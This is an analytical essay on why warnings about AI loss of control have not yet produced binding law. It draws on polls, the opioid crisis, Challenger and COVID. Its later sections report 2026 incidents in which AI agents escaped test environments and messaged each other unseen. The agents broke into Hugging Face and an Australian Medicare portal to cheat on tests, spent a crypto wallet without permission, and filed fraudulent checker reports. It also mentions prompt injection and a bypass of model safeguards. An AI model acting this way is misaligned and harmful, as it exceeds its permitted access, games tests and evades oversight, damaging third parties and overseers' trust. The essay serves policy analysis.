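It may also be unclear what worried people should ask for. When POLITICO's pollster offered a choice between pausing development and carrying on, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development slowed rather than stopped. "Slow down" is a poor campaign slogan because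 legislators can't tell from it what to vote for, and no one can check whether a company has complied.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s had a simpler demand, a "freeze" in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, building and deploying them. The clarity of that demand helped draw about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, though nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze, but the Senate rejected it and the freeze did not become law.

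AI campaigners have popular demands to choose from. Quinnipiac found that 86% of people would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 58% opposed building superintelligent AI at all. These questions mention drawbacks for companies or progress but none for the person answering, so support would probably fall if people expected to pay more or lose a service they liked. But support could fall a long way from 86% and still be a majority, so the lack of a popular demand cannot be a large part of the explanation.

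In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) blames how people deliver the warnings. In Wennerberg's view, Hubinger mentioned human extinction as though it were a "fun little factoid", and other researchers obscure it with careful qualifications. Most people who believed they had a substantial chance of dying within a few years would be frantic, so listeners conclude that the researchers don't mean it.

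The POLITICO poll counts against that last step, since more people thought the leaders' warnings were sincere than thought they were a stunt. But experts' calm could still discourage action, as the actors' calm did in the smoke-filled room. If someone warns of a 10% chance of extinction and then goes back to work at an AI company, the public may take that as a sign that there is no need to act. Coxon's account of frightened colleagues suggests that some insiders are less calm than they look.

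Wennerberg also noticed how little the people who fear extinction have to do with those who oppose data centres. When Wennerberg asked about this divide at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. Marx has dismissed the apocalypse in writing as a science-fiction story that helps AI companies. The divide may be a practical problem for campaigners, because opponents of data centres can win local elections that those who warn of extinction mostly cannot. To form an alliance, campaigners would have to persuade people who want lower electricity bills to care about tests of AI deception, and so far few seem interested.

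### Whether three months is too short

It may be too early to judge. Laws usually lag well behind opinion, even when a warning eventually succeeds. After the 1974 warning about the ozone layer, the US federal government took until 1978 to ban most aerosols containing the chemicals responsible, and an international agreement took until 1987. At the end of 1974, an observer would have found alarming headlines and no law, much as with AI at the end of 2026. California took a year to change its position.

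The American political calendar also made a quick response unlikely. The Congress elected in November does not meet until January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats made large gains in the House, and most voters in both parties want AI kept under human control, so the next Congress may be more willing to act. But Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Unless he drops his opposition to "robust regulation", a strong federal law before then would need many Republican votes.

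The argument from delay is weaker if one starts counting before September 2026, when the warning became loudest. Prominent researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and by October 2025 a majority of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The federal government has therefore had more than three years since the statement, and at least one since most of the public came to believe the warning, to pass a binding rule on loss of control.

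A normal delay could also be too long for this hazard. Wennerberg reports that the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect AI that can do the work of an AI company's researchers in 2027, and that they think it could then improve itself very quickly. The federal ban on aerosols came about four years after the warning. If Congress took as long to respond to the events of September 2026, the law would arrive around 2030.

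## Whether a serious accident would end neglect

Three years of warnings have not produced a binding federal law on loss of control in the United States, but an accident might. Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an incident that does enough damage to frighten governments but leaves them able to respond. Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that AI security experts had been saying for some time that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure.

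This hope assumes that a survivable accident will come before a catastrophic one. Early writers on AI safety often doubted that, because they expected AI to go from seeming safe to being uncontrollable very quickly. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later forum post, argues that their expectation looks weaker than it used to. Events in 2026 support that argument, since AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, but did limited damage. How people respond to such incidents is much less certain.

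### The pandemic as a practice run

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the COVID-19 pandemic to test how governments react to a disaster. He looked at gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how dangerous it could become. A ban on the riskiest experiments should have been much easier to get than controls on AI, because public money often pays for the experiments, no large industry depends on them, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. Yet the US government was still funding the research, and Soares thought people who wanted change had achieved "approximately nothing". Anyone who expects a good response to an AI accident therefore has to explain why governments would do better on a harder problem.

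Readers of the post replied that governments had responded strongly to the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug, and loose nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. One suggested that governments act when the people in charge feel personally at risk, the harm is sudden, the story is easy to tell, and possible responses already exist. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of those, so even a government's best past performance might not be enough.

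The September 11 attacks are mixed evidence on whether a serious accident would end neglect. The United States responded within weeks, and airport security has been stricter ever since. But the government also invaded Iraq, which had not taken part in the attacks. A serious AI accident could likewise produce a strong response that does little about its cause.

Soares may also have judged too early. Another reader pointed out that American campaigners expect to spend six to ten years on a major law. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and a pause in funding for it in the United States until officials had written new rules. Although the order came five years after the pandemic began and a later president could reverse it, it is still some government action.

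A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes a different objection from the writer Gwern, that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. Since nothing terrible happened that time, anyone who isn't already worried can call it a minor bug that engineers will soon fix. The post similarly describes ChatGPT's release as a warning to its writer, who had already spent years thinking about what such a system would mean. It says several other possible warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. If so, an accident cannot replace explaining the danger beforehand.

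### The opioid crisis

The opioid crisis in the United States shows how much harm can accumulate before a country responds. In 1996 Purdue Pharma began selling the strong painkiller OxyContin, and its sales representatives told doctors that very few patients would become addicted. Annual sales rose from $48 million to about $1.1 billion in four years. The death figures below come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and cover overdoses of all opioids, including heroin and illegally made fentanyl.

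| Year | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,000 | Opioid prescribing was rising quickly |
| 2007 | 18,500 | A Purdue company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin |
| 2011 | 22,800 | The CDC said painkiller overdoses had reached epidemic levels |
| 2017 | 47,600 | The federal government declared a public health emergency |
| 2022 | 81,800 | Deaths peaked |
| 2024 | About 55,000 | Deaths had fallen sharply |

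More than 170,000 people died in the crisis between 1999 and 2010, while the public response stayed muted. Cantor and colleagues used SARF to explain this attenuation in their 2022 study. Kasperson and colleagues report that the study found amplification after 2011. Features of the crisis began to trigger people's sense of risk, the media paid more attention, and the public increasingly looked for someone to hold accountable.

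No single event separated the two periods. The deaths were scattered across thousands of towns, and many people blamed the users. A plane crash that killed 200 people would have led to an investigation the same day, but by 2007 opioids were killing that many every four days.

The eventual response was substantial. Doctors cut opioid prescriptions from about 255 million in 2012 to 143 million in 2020, and drug makers, distributors and pharmacies agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle lawsuits. But many users had moved on to heroin and then fentanyl, so deaths kept rising for a decade after prescriptions began to fall. Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject in 2010, and studies by some economists suggest that this contributed to the deaths by pushing users towards heroin. The main response therefore targeted prescription opioids when users were already switching to other drugs.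 Rules written after an AI accident could have the same problem, and AI changes faster than the drug trade did.

Cantor and colleagues reasonably found SARF weak on economic incentives. The framework follows a warning from one station to the next, but a distributor who earned money on every shipment had a reason to keep shipping regardless of the warnings. Insurers often found pills cheaper than months of physiotherapy. A prediction of the response to an AI accident should therefore consider who would lose money from each possible remedy, as well as how the news covers the accident.

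### How survival makes a fault seem acceptable

An incident can also reassure people. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain NASA's decision to launch the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed the joints between their segments. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage these rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and decided there was still a margin of safety, so the shuttle flew again. They found worse damage on later flights and reached the same conclusion. Each safe return made the damage look more like a normal part of flying. In January 1986, the seals failed on *Challenger* and seven people died.

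Vaughan found that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that each decision seemed reasonable in light of the one before. She did not find that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The problem is hard to prevent because nobody has to be reckless for it to happen.

Safe flights were also weaker evidence of the shuttle's safety than they seemed. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last. Even if each launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be about 38% (0.96^24).

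After the disaster NASA stopped neglecting the seals, grounding the shuttles for 32 months and redesigning the joint. But it still treated a shuttle's safe return as proof that a known fault was safe, and it later came to accept another one, in which pieces of insulating foam broke off during launch and hit the shuttle. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and seven more people died.

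Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Both writers worry that hidden instructions in a web page or document could trick an AI system into doing something its user did not want. Companies know about this weakness, but they may keep giving AI systems more access until it causes a well-publicised loss. The idea also applies to loss of control, since a company that has caught ten misbehaving agents in time may feel more confident about catching the eleventh.

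### When people see what a remedy costs

Alarm can also fade. In the 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem but the public takes little interest. Then some event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving it. Their enthusiasm fades as they realise that a solution would cost a lot of money or require them to give up something they like. Many become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes over the news.

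Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority and comes from arrangements that benefit many other people. AI in 2026 fits both conditions, since its accidents have directly affected few people and more than a billion use it. But Downs gave examples of the cycle without testing it, and some issues return to public attention many times.

Downs also noticed that agencies and programmes created while people are alarmed tend to survive after the public loses interest. The EPA, founded in 1970, is a good example. A few months of alarm about AI could therefore have lasting effects if a government used them to set up a regulator, but not if it only held hearings.

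### Incidents that passed almost unnoticed

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several AI incidents from before that summer that might have caused alarm but mostly didn't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to do 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The news made front pages, but the main response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but few people outside the security industry seem to have noticed.

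People directed both of these attacks, so they were misuse rather than loss of control. A closer precedent came in April, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had got out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document. The essay suggests that later incidents got more attention partly because the companies stressed that they mattered. This is plausible, but the July breach was also more dramatic, and the essay does not separate the two explanations.

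### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI missed a chance to prevent the July breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that AI agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another without permission. On 5 July a different group fixed a security fault that the agents had caused, but didn't understand how much the messages mattered, and testing resumed. Within days the agents had found another way out, and they then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a test.

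The breach caused alarm, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Anthropic searched its own data and found three similar cases, and Meta disclosed another on 6 August. One company's admission therefore uncovered incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

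Some details also supported a calmer reading. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic blamed much of what happened on minor operational mistakes and impossibly hard tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Lawfare explains that the models were trying to cheat on a test, not to attack anyone. One contributor to the forum discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* had expected people to be convinced by an AI system that was clearly misaligned and trying to escape. A model that breaks into another company to improve its test score is alarming in a different way, and its behavior is easier to dismiss as the result of a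 badly designed test.

IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rejects the view that these were ordinary faults and places three incidents from that summer at Level 2 on the institute's loss-of-control scale. The two readings are compatible. Better security would have stopped the agents, but it was needed only because they ignored the limits people had set.

People who paid attention to the breach also drew opposite conclusions about policy. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders needed AI models with no restrictions, because American models had refused to help analyse the attack and the company had to use a Chinese one. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to promote open AI security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*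 describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

The US government had acted more forcefully in June, before the breach and without an accident to prompt it. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards that limit the use of Anthropic's Fable model for hacking, officials imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to switch off both Fable and Mythos for everyone. They lifted the controls two weeks later, when the company had strengthened the safeguards. The danger of hackers attacking banks and government networks was familiar, and Anthropic could fix the specific problem quickly. The response left no permanent rule.

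### Old incidents on a growing list

In another case, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, where they shared answers to timed research tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI acknowledged the episode only in September, after outside researchers had made it public. The company had classed it as a research question rather than a security incident.

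Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* also quotes OpenAI's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. A second case of the same misbehaviour should make people more worried, because it suggests that the first was not a fluke. OpenAI instead treated the similarity as a reason to say less, which is the clearest sign of normalisation in the 2026 record. Reuters reported another possible motive, that the company was already under pressure over Hugging Face.

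On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and a voluntary system for reporting them (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). A month later the list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. Another agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. Both had questioned in their written reasoning whether this was acceptable before going ahead. On 6 October a model whose job was to check other models tried to file fraudulent reports.

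Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, before July's alarm, and OpenAI found many of them months later, when it went back through its records. It has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. The growing list is therefore better evidence of how much OpenAI had missed than of how it behaved after the breach. It is harder to tell how such a list affects the public, because pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people find the nineteenth case less worrying than the first.

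The reporting system is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. California's law, for instance, requires a company to report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, and these incidents did neither.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia responded more strongly to a smaller incident. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

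OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before telling the Australian government, which it did by emailing an address that the public uses for cybersecurity tips. The email described a "security vulnerability", and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent, about three months after the breach itself.

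OpenAI and the agency both at first treated the first known AI break-in of its kind in Australia as a software fault, and it became a political matter only when it reached ministers. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for breaking mandatory safety rules or refusing independent checks. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to quickly notify the government of misaligned behaviour as well as harm. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI model from causing harm.

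A duty to notify quickly would have removed most of the 29 days, but not the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI recorded the breach. Only better monitoring could have shortened those 54 days, so the planned security rules may matter more than the reporting rule.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but conceded that its direct effects were minor. His response is close to what people who hope for a warning shot want, which is for a government to treat a small accident as evidence about larger ones. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was more reassuring, saying Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in their cybersecurity agencies.

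Several things made it easier for Australia to act. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese was already pushing for AI safeguards and that the breach reinforced this push. The company responsible was foreign, so strict rules would cost Australian firms relatively little. Australia had also recently banned children under 16 from holding accounts on popular social media platforms. But it had not passed the new AI rules by early December. *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes laws starting in 2027, which leaves time for alarm to fade and lobbying to begin.

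The table compares how people first treated each incident with what happened later.

| Incident | First treated as | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages inside OpenAI, May to July | A research observation, then a security fault | OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed testing |
| German wiki, May to June | A research matter similar to known cases | Outsiders exposed it, and OpenAI set up voluntary reporting |
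| Medicare portal, June | A software vulnerability | The government planned a regulator and new laws |
| Hugging Face, July | A serious security breach | Officials demanded answers, and other companies searched their records |

Alarm came first only at Hugging Face, where the victim was another company that noticed the attack and announced it.

### What would make a response last

A serious accident is probably more likely to end neglect if its cause is clear. In 1961 doctors traced severe birth defects to thalidomide, a drug that pregnant women took for morning sickness, and countries soon withdrew it. Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which may be one reason that gain-of-function rules took so long. These are only a few cases, chosen with hindsight, so the evidence is moderate at best. Investigators could explain the 2026 incidents unusually well because the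 agents had written down their reasoning. Future incidents may be harder to explain, since Fortune reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

The evidence that identifiable victims prompt people to act is weaker than its reputation suggests. In one experiment, people gave about twice as much to a charity when they read about one hungry girl as when they read statistics about millions. But a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of only 0.05, and a later attempt to replicate the original experiment found no effect. These studies also measured donations, which are very different from passing a law. Search data showed more interest in regulating AI after the press named a teenager who had died, but the opioid crisis had thousands of named victims and the response was still muted for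 more than a decade. Victims probably matter more when the public considers them blameless. In the 2026 incidents, the agents mainly harmed companies and government websites, so there were no victims with whom most people would identify.

Of the conditions that might make an accident lead to action, having a remedy ready has the best support. Few babies in the United States were harmed by thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug. Congress nevertheless passed a strict law in October 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs work, and they still have to. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a drug bill before the scandal, so Congress already had one to consider. The political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) supports a compatible conclusion. It found that earthquakes did more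 than hurricanes to advance new policy, largely because a community of scientists and engineers was ready to use them to argue for specific measures. However, the book compares only a few hazards, and they differ in many other ways.

A remedy can also be too narrow. Companies can fix a security hole in days, and many people will then consider the matter closed. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue accompanying METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, finds that routine monitoring could have caught every case it lists if the companies had applied it. Such monitoring is a cheap and obvious first step, but more capable systems may learn to avoid it. A commentary that Fortune (2026) ran after the July breach proposes the broader remedy of overseeing AI companies as governments oversee laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and plants that handle toxic chemicals.

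Australia's Medicare breach had a clear cause and a remedy the government was already preparing, but no victim the public could name. If parliament still passes strong rules in 2027, that would suggest a warning shot can lead to regulation without such a victim.
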